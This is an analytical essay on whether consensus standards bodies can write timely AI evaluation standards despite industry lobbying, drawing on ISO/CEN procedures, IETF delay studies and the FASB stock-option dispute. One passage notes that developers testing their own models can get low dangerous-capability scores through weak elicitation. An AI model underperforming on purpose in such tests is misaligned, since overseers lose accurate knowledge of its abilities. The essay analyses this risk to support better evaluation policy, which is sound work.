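# Can standards bodies produce AI evaluation standards in time when the industry lobbies them?

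## What a standard is, who writes it and what one for AI evaluation would fix

A technical standard is a document that a recognised body has agreed and published to set common requirements or methods for repeated use. Standards cover the dimensions of shipping containers, the strength of motorcycle helmets and how companies report their profits. Legislatures rely on standards because it is much easier to require that a product be safe than to specify how to check that it is. This difficulty is acute for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires certain AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack, but it does not specify how accurate they must be, on which tasks, or who should measure this.

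Whoever settles those points has a good deal of power, since the same system can pass one reasonable test and fail another. In the EU, the job has gone largely to standards bodies, organisations that develop standards under published procedures. Their committees include experts from industry, public authorities, universities and consumer groups. Firms that build AI have a financial stake in what these committees decide, and they lobby them. Lobbying here means any attempt by an affected party to change a standard, from a technical comment on a draft to a threat made through legislators. People who know the field disagree about whether committees under that kind of pressure can produce standards for testing AI while the standards are still useful.

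### Standards and the things people confuse them with

Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile*, a Romanian news report, explains that a law can require a toy to be safe without setting out all the tests the manufacturer has to run, and that the standard supplies that detail. Courts enforce the law against everyone it covers, but following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it.

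A regulator's guidance is its own reading of the law, which it can issue and rewrite without the agreement of the firms concerned. A company policy on testing is one developer's promise, which it can withdraw on its own. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers, such as a few thousand exam questions and a key. Any research group can publish one, and many do, but a benchmark does not settle who should run the test, how hard they should try to get a good score out of the model, or what score is good enough.

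An AI evaluation is a test or study that measures what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how safe it is. An evaluation standard specifies how to design, run, score or report such a test. A process standard specifies what an organisation must do and record, but not what results its product must achieve. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a process standard that helps companies set up a system for managing their AI work. A company could follow it fully and still have a model that does badly on safety tests.

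### How ISO and CEN make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have national standards bodies as members, one per country. The national bodies that commit to working actively on a committee are its participating members, or P-members. The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) set out the procedure that both organisations follow.

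A standard begins with a proposal, usually from a national body or a committee. The P-members vote on it, normally over 12 weeks. To pass, it needs the support of two-thirds of those voting. At least four or five members, depending on the committee's size, must also commit experts to the work. A vote against counts only if the member gives a reason.

A project leader and the promised experts then write a working draft. No ballot limits how long this takes. When the draft is ready, the committee's secretariat sends it to the national bodies for a comment period of eight to sixteen weeks. This is the committee stage, when most of the bargaining over content is supposed to happen. The committee has to respond to every comment, and it redrafts and recirculates the text until the chair judges that there is consensus. The chair can skip the committee stage if the experts already agree.

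All national bodies then vote on the draft in a 12-week public enquiry. The draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee makes technical changes afterwards, a final draft usually goes to a second vote, which lasts six weeks and has the same thresholds. No further technical changes are allowed at that stage. ISO or IEC then publishes the standard within six weeks. The committee must review a first edition within five years, and each time it confirms the text, it can put off the next review by up to 12 years.

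The usual voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, or close to nine months, not counting the time it takes to write the draft and answer objections. A training chart in Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, drawn up under slightly older rules, gives up to 36 months for the default route and nine for the shortest. Under the current Directives, ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached its final vote within 36 months, though they allow one extension of up to a year.

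Europe has three recognised standards bodies. According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), CEN covers most sectors, CENELEC covers electrical technology and ETSI covers telecommunications and information technology. CEN and CENELEC often start from an ISO or IEC text and follow a similar procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) require at least five members to commit to a new project. National bodies may not publish rival standards on the subject while the work goes on. The enquiry lasts 12 weeks. To approve a text, CEN needs 55% of the votes cast, from countries with 65% of the population of all those that voted. Members must then adopt the standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standards. They review it at least every five years.

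The January 2026 rules gave members eight weeks for the last step, the formal vote that follows the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* cuts this to four weeks, starting in the last quarter of 2026. From early 2027, a draft that passes its enquiry without technical changes will go straight to publication. These changes save little time compared with drafting, which took 2.6 to 2.7 years for an ordinary European standard in 2024, according to figures in CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*.

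### What consensus means, and a board that does without it

Much depends on the chair's judgement that there is consensus. ISO/IEC use the definition in their 2004 vocabulary guide, which is general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also have tried to take account of all parties' views and to reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not imply unanimity, according to a note to the definition.

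Almost every term in that definition calls for a judgement, which the committee's leadership makes under the Directives. It decides, case by case, who the concerned interests are and whether an objector is an important part of them. Opposition is "sustained" only if people voice it at minuted meetings and keep it up. Even sustained opposition does not necessarily block the work. The leadership has to try in good faith to resolve the objection, but if it fails it can record the objection and go on, and the objectors can appeal. If there is doubt about a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle it. At CEN and CENELEC, the chair similarly seeks unanimity, then consensus, and the committee can decide by majority if there is doubt.

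Under the rules, no company can block a standard, and companies have no vote of their own in the ballots. But an opponent may not need a vote, because ISO and IEC cancel projects that overrun. Keeping a committee redrafting for three or four years has the same effect as defeating the standard in a ballot. The committee can instead publish a Technical Specification, a lesser document meant for subjects still under development, but this also requires a two-thirds majority.

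The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that has set US accounting standards since 1973, works differently. It has seven full-time members, who cut their ties with their former employers. The board studies a problem, publishes a proposed standard called an exposure draft, takes written comments from anyone, debates them in public and decides by simple majority vote. Companies whose accounts the standard will govern can argue their case, but the board does not need their agreement.

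Zeff (2021) writes in *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* that the standard setters before the full-time board were part-time bodies of the accountants' professional institute, with few staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, intervened actively in their work. It had more regard for the full-time board, and the two settled into consulting each other. From the 1990s, Zeff writes, firms and banks that strongly opposed a standard turned increasingly to members of Congress, hoping to make the board back down. A board without industry votes is therefore still open to pressure, though the pressure has to come from outside and is easier to see.

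### How a voluntary document comes close to binding

European law gives some voluntary standards legal effect. A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In its published answers on AI standards, the Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must disprove compliance.

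Under an arrangement dating from 1985, EU legislation sets only "essential requirements" and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Gândul puts the number of harmonised standards at about 3,650, out of some 27,000 European standards.

A firm can ignore a harmonised standard and comply with the law in some other way, but it then has to devise its own method and show that the method satisfies the law. Small firms in particular seldom have the resources to do this. Following the standard is cheaper and safer, so the choice is somewhat theoretical. In line with this, EU courts have ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

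For the same reason, the Commission keeps some control. It writes the request, sends observers to the committee and assesses the finished text before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can still object afterwards. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with the technical content if the text follows the proper procedure and matches the law. A standard on testing is nearly all technical content, so this limit applies to most of it.

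Harmonised standards took 6.1 years on average from request to citation, according to 2024 data from the Commission's own evaluation, quoted by CEN and CENELEC. The Commission took 1.7 years to prepare and adopt the request. Drafting took 3.1 years for a text written in Europe and 4.4 for one based on ISO or IEC work, and submission and citation took another 1.2. Ordinary standards take 2.6 or 2.7 years to draft, and CEN and CENELEC attribute the difference to the extra checks on harmonised standards. They may be right, but they were answering a complaint in the European Parliament that standards take eight years, and the averages can't show that the checks are the cause, because people may also fight harder over standards with legal force.

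JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is writing the standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, accuses a few large companies of dominating the committee. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* notes that the drafting is behind schedule. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, all of them for what the Act calls high-risk systems. Judging by their titles, several areas, such as risk management, record keeping and quality management, mainly need process standards. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are the closest to evaluation. The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. These models have a voluntary code of practice instead, and following it brings no presumption of conformity.

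### What an evaluation standard would have to fix

Suppose a law barred general-purpose models from giving novices serious help in breaking into computer networks. Somebody would have to decide seven things before anyone could say whether a model complied.

1. The property measured. Hacking ability might mean spotting a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, or carrying an intrusion through from start to finish. "Help to a novice" is another property again, and measuring it takes human volunteers, some with the model and some without.
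2. The tasks. How many, how hard, how close to real networks, and whether they stay secret. If the tasks are public, a model may have met the answers in training.
3. The effort spent drawing out the model's abilities, which specialists call elicitation. Testers can ask once in plain words, or they can give the model software tools, a large computing budget, many attempts and extra training for the job. A lazy test makes a capable model look harmless.
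4. The scoring. Take a model that solves a task in one attempt out of twenty. On a single attempt its success rate is 5%. If it gets ten independent attempts and one success is enough, the rate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty attempts it is about 92%.
5. The pass level, meaning the score at which the model counts as too dangerous, or as safe enough.
6. Who tests: the developer, an auditor whom the developer pays, or a public institute, and with how much access to the model.
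7. What the tester reports, to whom, and in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

A committee can leave any of these open. If it agreed on tasks, elicitation and reporting but not on a pass level, people could usefully compare results across models, but the standard wouldn't determine whether any model passed. Leaving elicitation open does more damage. Developers often run the tests themselves, and a developer that wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities can get one by not trying very hard to elicit them. Outsiders who see only the score can't tell whether this happened.

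This is also why the method attracts lobbying. A firm that would look bad opposing safety tests in public can argue in committee for one attempt instead of fifty. Its argument may be sound, because fifty attempts cost more and perhaps few real attackers would make that many. Engineers often make such arguments in good faith, so it is hard to tell honest objections from self-interested ones, and sometimes the same person makes both.

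### The pessimistic argument

Put together, the procedure and the stakes suggest a gloomy forecast. It runs as follows.

1. Standards bodies write evaluation standards by consensus.
2. Consensus is slow when the parties' stakes conflict.
3. The firms that an AI evaluation standard would affect hold large stakes in it, many of the committee seats and much of the expertise.
4. Those firms can delay, block or bend a standard that would cost them money.
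5. AI changes faster than the process runs.

Therefore standards for AI evaluation will come late or weak.

Because the argument predicts that a standard will be late or weak, a counterexample has to be both prompt and demanding. A committee that publishes on time by dropping the pass level doesn't refute the argument, and neither does one that insists on a pass level but finishes after the models it was considering are no longer in use.

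The argument still has weaknesses. The FASB is an exception to the first premise, at least outside AI. The fourth premise is about what firms can do, but the conclusion depends on their actually doing it. Some may prefer a strict standard, because their rivals would fail it or because one common test is cheaper than a different one in every country. The argument also needs to specify what a standard would be late for. All five premises are factual claims, and the following sections test them against the record of standards in accounting, the internet, product safety and AI.

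## Why agreement takes time, and what would count as timely

An AI evaluation standard can be late for the law, for a decision or for the technology, and it may be late for one but in time for another. This qualifies the pessimistic argument that such standards will come late or weak.

A standard is late for the law if it doesn't exist by the fixed date on which a legal duty starts. This is usually the worry when people complain that the standards for the EU AI Act are behind schedule.

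An evaluation standard is late for a particular decision if it arrives after someone had to make that decision, such as whether to release a model or whether a ministry should buy it. Most of these decisions recur, so a standard that misses five releases can still help with the sixth, but some are irreversible. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, and a test method that arrives a month later can't change that.

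Finally, a standard is late for the technology if, by the time people start using it, its method no longer measures what the committee meant it to measure.

Suppose a law requires models to be tested for hacking ability from January 2030. A committee begins work in 2027, picks 200 hacking tasks and publishes its standard in mid-2029. If every new model since 2028 can solve all 200, the standard has met the legal deadline but is already useless for telling new models apart. Suppose another committee sets rules only for how testers must report the number of attempts and the computing budget, and doesn't publish until 2032. Its standard is two years late and was unavailable for every model released in that time, but the method works as well as it would have in 2027. The legislature could also postpone the requirement so that a late standard meets the deadline, but the standard wouldn't be available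 any sooner.

### How long a test stays useful

Going by the usual times at ISO and CEN, a standard takes about three years, and a harmonised one longer.

Benchmarks often become saturated faster than that. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are so close that it hardly separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (February 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that 42.9% of those released in the previous 24 months were already saturated, as were 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. So if a committee wrote a new benchmark into its first draft and published three years later, the odds would be roughly even that the benchmark was already saturated. Models have improved a great deal since February, so the figures for those 60 benchmarks are probably too low by now.

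The gap between the two percentages is surprisingly small. The benchmarks in the younger group were perhaps a year old on average. If 43% of benchmarks wore out every year, only about 6% would still work after five years, yet 45% of the old ones do. Survivorship may explain some of this, since researchers tend to stop reporting results on worn-out benchmarks and a later study could easily miss them. But the small gap also suggests that benchmarks vary a lot in how long they last, with some wearing out within months and others lasting for years. If so, a slow committee could do quite well by choosing its tasks carefully.

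According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), older image-recognition tests drove progress for years, but a benchmark now lasts months. The paper advises choosing benchmarks on which the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10%, since one on which the top model scores 80% at launch is already obsolete. It also cites Ofir Press, the creator of a well-known programming benchmark, who suggests questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

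A committee could gain time this way, but if no existing model can do any of the tasks, nobody can check on real models whether the tasks measure the right thing. A regulator would also see scores of zero for years and then, perhaps suddenly, higher ones. That might be tolerable for a dangerous ability, because zero is the result the regulator hopes for.

Saturation also harms some tests less than others. A hacking test on which every model gets full marks still shows that they can all hack at that level, though not how much further they can go. But once every model gets full marks on a test of refusing harmful requests, a standard based on that test certifies them all. And an evaluation standard need not contain a benchmark. Tasks and pass levels go out of date quickly, as do instructions for drawing out a model's abilities, because the tools for doing that keep changing. Rules on who tests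 and what they report should last much longer.

### The committee as a war of attrition

Committees can be slow even when every member wants a standard. Economists often explain this as a war of attrition, a contest in which delay hurts both sides and whoever gives up first loses. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, were the first to model standards committees this way.

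Suppose two firms on a committee each have their own method for testing models. Each would rather have the other's method as the standard than no standard, but would much prefer its own. A standard is worth W to a firm if it uses that firm's method and L if it uses the other's, and each month of delay costs each firm c. Suppose W − L is 60 million euros and c is 1 million euros.

Neither firm can afford to be predictable. If B knew that A would give in after ten months, B would simply wait, and A would do better to give in at once. In the balanced solution, each firm therefore gives in with the same small probability every month, and that probability has to leave the other firm indifferent between holding out and conceding. Holding out for one more month costs 1 million and brings a chance p of gaining 60 million, so p must be 1 in 60, or in general c/(W − L). As either firm may crack, the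 chance that the contest ends in a given month is about twice that, 1 in 30. The expected delay is

(W − L) / 2c = 60 / 2 = 30 months.

If only 30 million is at stake, the expected delay falls to 15 months. These are averages, and individual delays vary widely. With 60 million at stake, the contest has a 30% chance of lasting more than 36 months, the point at which ISO and IEC cancel a project, although firms that saw the deadline coming would change their behaviour.

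The two firms also spend 60 million between them over the 30 months, as much as the prize they are fighting over is worth. On average, each ends up no better off than if it had conceded on the first day. If they had tossed a coin that day to decide the winner, each would have been 30 million better off on average.

The calculation rests on a number of assumptions:

- There are two sides with equal stakes and equal costs, and each knows the other's.
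- One side's method wins outright. They can't split the difference or pay each other off.
- The monthly cost stays the same, and there is no deadline.
- Neither side has a reputation for never giving in. If one had, the other might concede immediately and there would be no delay.
- Delay hurts both sides.

Real committees sometimes violate each of these assumptions, but most violations do little to change the general point. Compromise, for instance, is common and shortens the fight. The last assumption is the weak one for AI evaluation. Firms that need their products to work together lose money while they wait for a standard, but a developer that expects to do badly on a test may lose nothing by waiting, or even gain. Its c is then zero or negative, so it has no reason ever to concede, and the formula no longer gives a finite delay. Something outside the committee, such as a law that applies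 whether or not the standard is ready, has to make the developer lose by waiting.

### What happened when the internet became a business

The model predicts that committees slow down as the commercial stakes rise. Simcoe (2010) tested this prediction in *Standard Setting Committees* on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2012.

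The IETF suited the study because its commercial stakes changed so much. Academics and government researchers dominated its early meetings. As the internet became commercial, the private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% in 2001. The IETF also keeps public archives of its drafts and its committees' emails. Simcoe used 2,601 drafts that 249 committees received between 1993 and 2003, excluding those that were never revised. Of these, 1,053 became standards, 553 became informational or experimental documents, and nearly all the rest expired.

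The informational and experimental documents make the study persuasive. They go through the same review as standards, often in the same committee, but the IETF doesn't endorse them and nobody has to comply with them, so firms have little reason to fight them. If commercial committees were slow only because their subjects were complicated or their chairs were busy, both kinds of document should be delayed equally, whereas fights over the endorsement should delay standards more.

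Simcoe measured how commercial a committee was by the share of email domains on its mailing list over the previous year that ended in .com or .net. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. In his main estimate, each percentage-point increase in the ratio added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any effect on the other documents. The ratio rose by 30 points across all the committees, so commercialisation added about 234 days, or nearly eight months, to a process that took 2.1 years on average.

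Simcoe also estimated the effect in several other ways. It fell to 5.4 days per point when he compared documents only within the same committee, and it was 4.2 when he looked at standards alone. The highest estimate, 12.3, corrected for authors who met strong opposition to a proposed standard and published it as an informational document instead. One such draft went through 48 revisions before the switch. These switches hide part of the effect because they make informational documents, which are expected to face little conflict, look slow. To correct for them, Simcoe used words such as "must" and "should" in the first version of a draft to infer its author's original intent. Over 30 points, the estimates range from four months to a year.

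The slowdown was worst in the parts of the internet's design where firms were inventing new products, and close to zero in the older layers underneath. AI evaluation is much more like the parts where firms were inventing. Relative to the other documents, standards with an author from a university or a non-profit also took about five months longer than those from firms alone. Simcoe attributes this to such authors having less to trade, because they can't offer a rival a patent licence or a favour in another committee. This result is shakier, since it is no longer statistically significant when documents are compared within committees.

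An email address is a crude measure of financial interest, and firms were not randomly assigned to committees. Still, the same pattern appears under quite different methods. I know of no comparable measurement for AI standards.

### Delay without a fight

Conflict explains only part of the wait. Firms had little commercial reason to fight over the informational and experimental documents, yet these still took 595 days on average, against 774 for standards. Over the decade, they slowed by 31 days a year, roughly three-fifths of the 49-day yearly slowdown for standards. The variables in Simcoe's main estimate, including the size of the draft and how busy the committee was, together account for only 18% of the variation in how long documents took.

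Some of the remaining time is due to technical difficulty, since a first draft is often wrong and finding out why takes several rounds of comments. Some is due to labour, because standards bodies generally don't pay the experts who write their texts, and those experts have to do the work on an employer's time or their own. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites a 2002 estimate that a medium-sized or large company spends $50,000 a year on each standards body it takes part in. A university group or a charity would struggle to afford that.

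*Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018), a later study of the IETF, estimates how much gets lost this way. The study covers 16,000 proposals, of which 24% were published, and uses a statistical model of an author who, after each round, either revises the draft or gives up. By its estimates, 60% of the proposals were good enough to publish eventually, but authors abandoned about two-thirds of the good ones. Each revision of a good draft had about a 17% chance of the breakthrough that settles whether it will win consensus. At that rate, more than half of good drafts would still be waiting for that breakthrough after three revisions, which helps explain why a busy engineer would stop.

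Nobody directly observes whether an abandoned draft was good, so the two-thirds figure depends on the model being right. "Good" here means only that the draft could have won consensus. Still, the finding means that studies of published standards miss a large part of the loss, because they measure how long those standards took and leave out the abandoned drafts.

Authors learned fastest whether their draft would succeed when a moderate share of the emails about it came from .com addresses, a sign of commercial interest. They learned more slowly when the share was very low or very high. Firms bring expertise and attention as well as conflict, so a committee that excluded them might not be any faster.

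Different causes of delay call for different remedies. Paying experts to revise drafts should help if too little labour is holding up the work, and a subsidy for revisions increased the number of published documents in simulations by Ganglmair and colleagues. It would do little to resolve a deadlock. Similarly, Farrell and Simcoe argue that meeting more often helps with technical work but is unlikely to help when the committee is mostly bargaining. In the example of the two firms, extra meetings that doubled the monthly cost would halve the delay, so the total cost to the firms would still be 60 million.

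In AI evaluation it will be hard to tell these causes apart, because they reinforce each other. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) point out in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that people become more sceptical of what an interested party says about its own design when technical performance is hard to measure. The science of testing AI is young, so people have plenty of honest doubts about any method, and a committee member has good reason to suspect that a rival's doubts are not honest. Simcoe's approach suggests that conflict is the more likely cause if a committee's voluntary guidance moves quickly while its texts with legal force stall, and the gap grows with the number of affected firms involved.

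### The case for waiting

A delay can also be worthwhile. Farrell and Saloner compared a committee with a market in which firms commit to a design and hope that others follow. The committee was slower but more likely to end in agreement, and it performed better overall even after they accounted for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but can also go ahead on their own, performed better still. Markets can cause delays too. When two incompatible designs for faster modems were competing in the 1990s, consumers seem to have put off buying either. The equivalent in AI would be every developer quickly publishing results from its own tests, with no way to compare them.

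Waiting may also improve the standard. In the simple example, the two methods were equally good, so the fight only wasted time. Farrell and Simcoe assume instead that each side privately knows the quality of its own proposal, and that both sides gain more from a better standard. The side with the weaker proposal then gives up first, since it has less to gain by winning and can expect more from the other side's proposal. The better proposal therefore wins, but only after the delay needed to find out which one it is.

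The delay grows steeply with the stakes. Suppose a proposal's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the firms discount the future at 10% a year. If the winner gets twice as much out of the standard as the loser, Farrell and Simcoe's equations give an average delay of 2.3 years. If it gets five times as much, the delay is 9.1 years. In such cases it is better to let the contest run until the very poor proposals have dropped out, and then have a neutral member pick one of the survivors, even at random. The best time to do this is after about 14 months with the lower stakes and after six months with the higher ones.

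There is some evidence that slower standards are better, but it doesn't show that the arguing improved them. In earlier drafts of his study, Simcoe found that the standards that took longest also attracted more citations, and that this did not hold for the informational and experimental documents. But as he acknowledges, important standards probably attract both more citations and more argument.

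For AI evaluation the screening argument seems to me weaker than it is for internet protocols.

Holding out reveals quality only if the side with the better method is also more willing to wait. Farrell and Simcoe note that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so a war of attrition may favour large firms' proposals whatever their merits. With a safety test, the developer that would fail a strict version has the most to gain from holding out, and a better test gives it more reason to. Meanwhile, the people the test should protect bear much of the harm from the delay, and most of them have no seat on the committee.

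## Why firms lobby over the method of measurement: the case of stock options

A developer that expects to fail a strict test gains by delaying it, but can gain just as much by getting a more lenient method into the standard. To outsiders, a fight over method looks like a dispute among specialists. Accounting has a long record of such disputes, and large sums can be at stake even when the companies' business doesn't change.

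### How a measurement moves money

A company that switches to another accounting method has the same cash, factories and customers the next morning. Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman explained in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (1978) why managers fight over methods anyway. They assumed that managers lobby in their own interest, and they described five channels through which a reported profit affects real money:

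- Taxes. Tax law mostly has its own rules for calculating profit, but legislators may later bring them into line with a new accounting method.
- Regulation. A commission that sets electricity prices looks at the utility's reported costs, so higher reported costs can justify higher prices.
- Political costs. High profits at a well-known company invite special taxes, antitrust cases and public anger.
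- Bookkeeping costs. Somebody has to collect the new figures.
- Managers' pay. Bonuses often depend on reported profit, unless the directors adjust the formula.

Lower reported profits can help a company with tax authorities, regulators and politicians, but they reduce its managers' bonuses. Politicians focus mostly on large companies, so Watts and Zimmerman predicted that large companies would support a new method that lowered their reported profits. All other companies would oppose a change if the extra bookkeeping cost enough to make lobbying worthwhile.

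Watts and Zimmerman tested this on letters that companies sent to the FASB in the 1970s, when it was considering price-level accounting, which corrects accounts for inflation. Suppose a company bought a machine for 100 million dollars and writes off the cost over ten years. If prices have since risen by 50%, the correction raises the yearly charge from 10 million to 15 million and lowers profit by 5 million. A company with large debts may see its profit rise instead, because inflation erodes what it owes. For each company that had taken a position, Watts and Zimmerman estimated whether the correction would raise or lower its profit. Among companies whose profits would fall, the larger ones were more likely to support the change, as predicted.

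The test covered only about fifty companies, all of which chose to write in. Size is also a rough stand-in for political exposure. Large companies can handle extra bookkeeping more easily, for example, so the study can't separate the effect of political exposure from other effects of size. It also didn't test whether the lobbying succeeded.

### One grant, two methods

A stock option gives an employee the right, for some years, to buy a share in the company at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If the share price rises above this, the employee can buy the share and sell it at a profit. If it doesn't, the employee lets the option lapse and loses nothing.

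Suppose a company whose shares trade at $50 gives its staff a million five-year options with an exercise price of $50. Under a 1972 rule that the FASB inherited from its predecessor, companies measured an option's cost as its intrinsic value, the amount by which the share price exceeds the exercise price, normally on the day of the grant. Here that is 50 − 50 = 0, so the company reports no cost. Since companies typically set the exercise price at or above the market price, most reported no cost for their options.

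The alternative is fair value, which is roughly what an investor would pay for the same right. The best-known way to estimate it is the Black-Scholes formula of 1973:

value = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the share price, K the exercise price, r the interest rate and T the option's life in years. Volatility, σ, measures how much the share price moves around in a year. N(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 40% volatility, 5% interest and no dividends, d₁ is 0.727 and d₂ is −0.168, which gives

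value = 50 × 0.766 − 38.94 × 0.433 = about 21.4 dollars.

The 38.94 is the sum that would grow to 50 dollars in five years at 5%.

The million options therefore cost nothing under the 1972 rule and about 21.4 million dollars under fair value. If staff earn the options over three years and the company makes 10 million a year before counting them, it reports a yearly profit of 10 million under the first method and 2.9 million under the second.

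Fair value also depends on the choice of volatility. The same option is worth 18.0 dollars at 30% volatility and 28.0 at 60%, because a more volatile share has more chance of a large gain while the holder's loss stays limited. At zero volatility the option is still worth 11.1 dollars, because the holder does not have to pay the 50 dollars until the fifth year.

The 1972 rule usually produced a charge for performance options, which depended on the company meeting a target. Ordinary options looked free, even when they were worth more. According to FASB's *Accounting for Stock-Based Compensation* (1995), pay consultants told the Board that companies granted far fewer performance options for this reason. So the method was already influencing how companies paid people before anyone proposed to change it.

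### Twenty years to change a rule

In the early 1980s, groups including the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), most of the larger accounting firms and some industry representatives asked the FASB to reconsider the 1972 rule. The Board took up the project in March 1984. Each time the issue came up over the next few years, its members voted unanimously that options were a cost. In 1988 they set the project aside to consider the broader question of how to distinguish a company's debts from its equity. They resumed the project in 1992.

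In June 1993 the Board published a draft that would have required companies to charge the fair value of options against profit. The draft proposed three years of footnote disclosure before any charge began, but this did little to reduce opposition. Technology companies, which relied on options to recruit staff, were the angriest. The SEC Historical Society's *“Worthless” Stock Options* reproduces a memo for a rally in Silicon Valley in March 1994, which blamed the threat to employees' options on "7 FASB Bureaucrats". The six largest accounting firms also wrote jointly to the Board to express concern about the charge.

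The opponents found allies in both parties. The Senate Banking Committee's *Employee Stock Options* (1994) records a hearing in October 1993 at which Senator Bill Bradley, a Democrat, said that Congress could not stay silent while the Board endangered entrepreneurship for the sake of "questionable accounting purity". Phil Gramm, a Republican, called the draft "a stupid proposal". He said he would vote for a resolution against it and, if that failed, would try to overturn it by law. Both said they were reluctant to involve Congress in accounting standards.

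The SEC oversees the Board, so its support mattered. Levitt (1994), the SEC's chairman, wrote to a senator in January that the Board should continue its work and that it was inappropriate for Congress to write accounting standards. On 3 May the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution opposing the draft (Wrege, Myring and Schroeder, 2005, *Accounting For Stock Based Employee Compensation*). The resolution was not binding, and the Senate also passed another against setting accounting rules by law. But Levitt then advised the Board not to risk its own future by requiring the charge.

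The Board gave way on 14 December 1994. Los Angeles Times' *Accounting Board Backs Down on Stock Options* (1994) reports that its members acknowledged yielding to political pressure. The final standard of October 1995 encouraged companies to deduct the fair value of options from profit, but let them keep the 1972 method if they showed in a footnote what their profit would have been with that deduction. Two of the seven members dissented because they thought controversy was no reason to leave a cost out of the accounts.

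Few companies took up the encouragement until accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and elsewhere made investors suspicious of reported profits. Coca-Cola switched in July 2002, and about 575 companies had done so by July 2004, according to the opening statements in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *FASB Proposals on Stock Option Expensing* (2004). By then the Board had published a new draft requiring the charge. Congress was divided this time. PLANSPONSOR's *Congress Weighs in on Both Sides of Options Expensing* (2003) reports that two groups of members had written to the Board on opposite sides as early as February 2003.

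A House committee approved a bill that would have limited the charge to options held by a company's five top executives and set volatility to zero when valuing them. At the 2004 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman said zero volatility would probably make the options worth nothing on paper. He overstated the effect, since the 50-dollar option above would still be worth 11.1 dollars, but fixing that one parameter would have cut the reported cost by almost half.

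The SEC supported the Board throughout this second fight. On 16 December 2004 the Board voted unanimously to require the charge, as Frederic W. Cook & Co.'s *FASB Issues Final Statement on Accounting for Share-Based Payment* (2004) reported. In an interview quoted by CFO, a magazine for finance executives, Levitt later called his advice to retreat "the biggest mistake I made" in eight years at the SEC.

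The process took more than 20 years, even though the board decides by majority and gives industry no vote. Consensus rules therefore can't be the only reason contested standards come late.

Watts and Zimmerman's theory explains only part of what happened. Small technology companies opposed a rule that would lower their profits, as the theory predicts. But it also predicts that large companies will support such a rule, and in 1993 the major business associations opposed it too. One explanation is that executives of large companies held options themselves and did not want their directors to start counting the cost. The theory fits events better after the scandals, when leaving the cost out had become embarrassing and General Motors, Ford and Citigroup were among the companies that adopted the charge voluntarily.

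### Were the opponents right?

Opponents argued that options cost the company no cash. Gramm imagined a profitable company piling up money in the bank while its accounts showed a loss because of the options it had granted. He said shareholders bear the cost, because new shares dilute their stake, while the company itself loses nothing.

The Board replied that companies already record a cost when they pay for services with shares instead of cash. If a company sells options to investors for 21.4 million dollars and spends the money on wages, it has a wage cost of 21.4 million. If it gives the same options directly to its staff for the same work, it has paid just as much. The Board gave a similar answer to the complaint that recording this cost counts it twice. When the company sells the options to investors and spends the money on wages, profit falls and the number of potential shares rises,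 and nobody objects to showing both.

Leaving the cost out also distorts comparisons between companies. In FASB's example, three companies each report 6 million dollars of pay. One grants no options, while the others give 20% and 40% of their total pay in options. Their true total pay is 6, 7.5 and 10 million dollars.

Wrege and colleagues extend the no-cash argument with the example of a company that earns 25,000 dollars a year in cash for five years and records an expense of 10,000 a year for options that nobody ever exercises. The company ends up with 125,000 dollars more in the bank, but has reported total profits of only 75,000. They conclude that the accounts don't reflect economic reality.

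The example is awkward for the Board, but the staff worked for five years partly in return for a chance of gain, and the shareholders bore the risk that the options would pay off. Similarly, an insurer that pays no claims in a year has still sold something of value. A company could avoid the mismatch by waiting until employees exercise their options and recording their gains as the expense. Unexercised options would then cost nothing, and very successful ones would cost a great deal. But according to the Board, the people who complained most about the mismatch were generally "adamantly opposed" to this method. That suggests many of them cared more about reporting a low expense than an accurate one.

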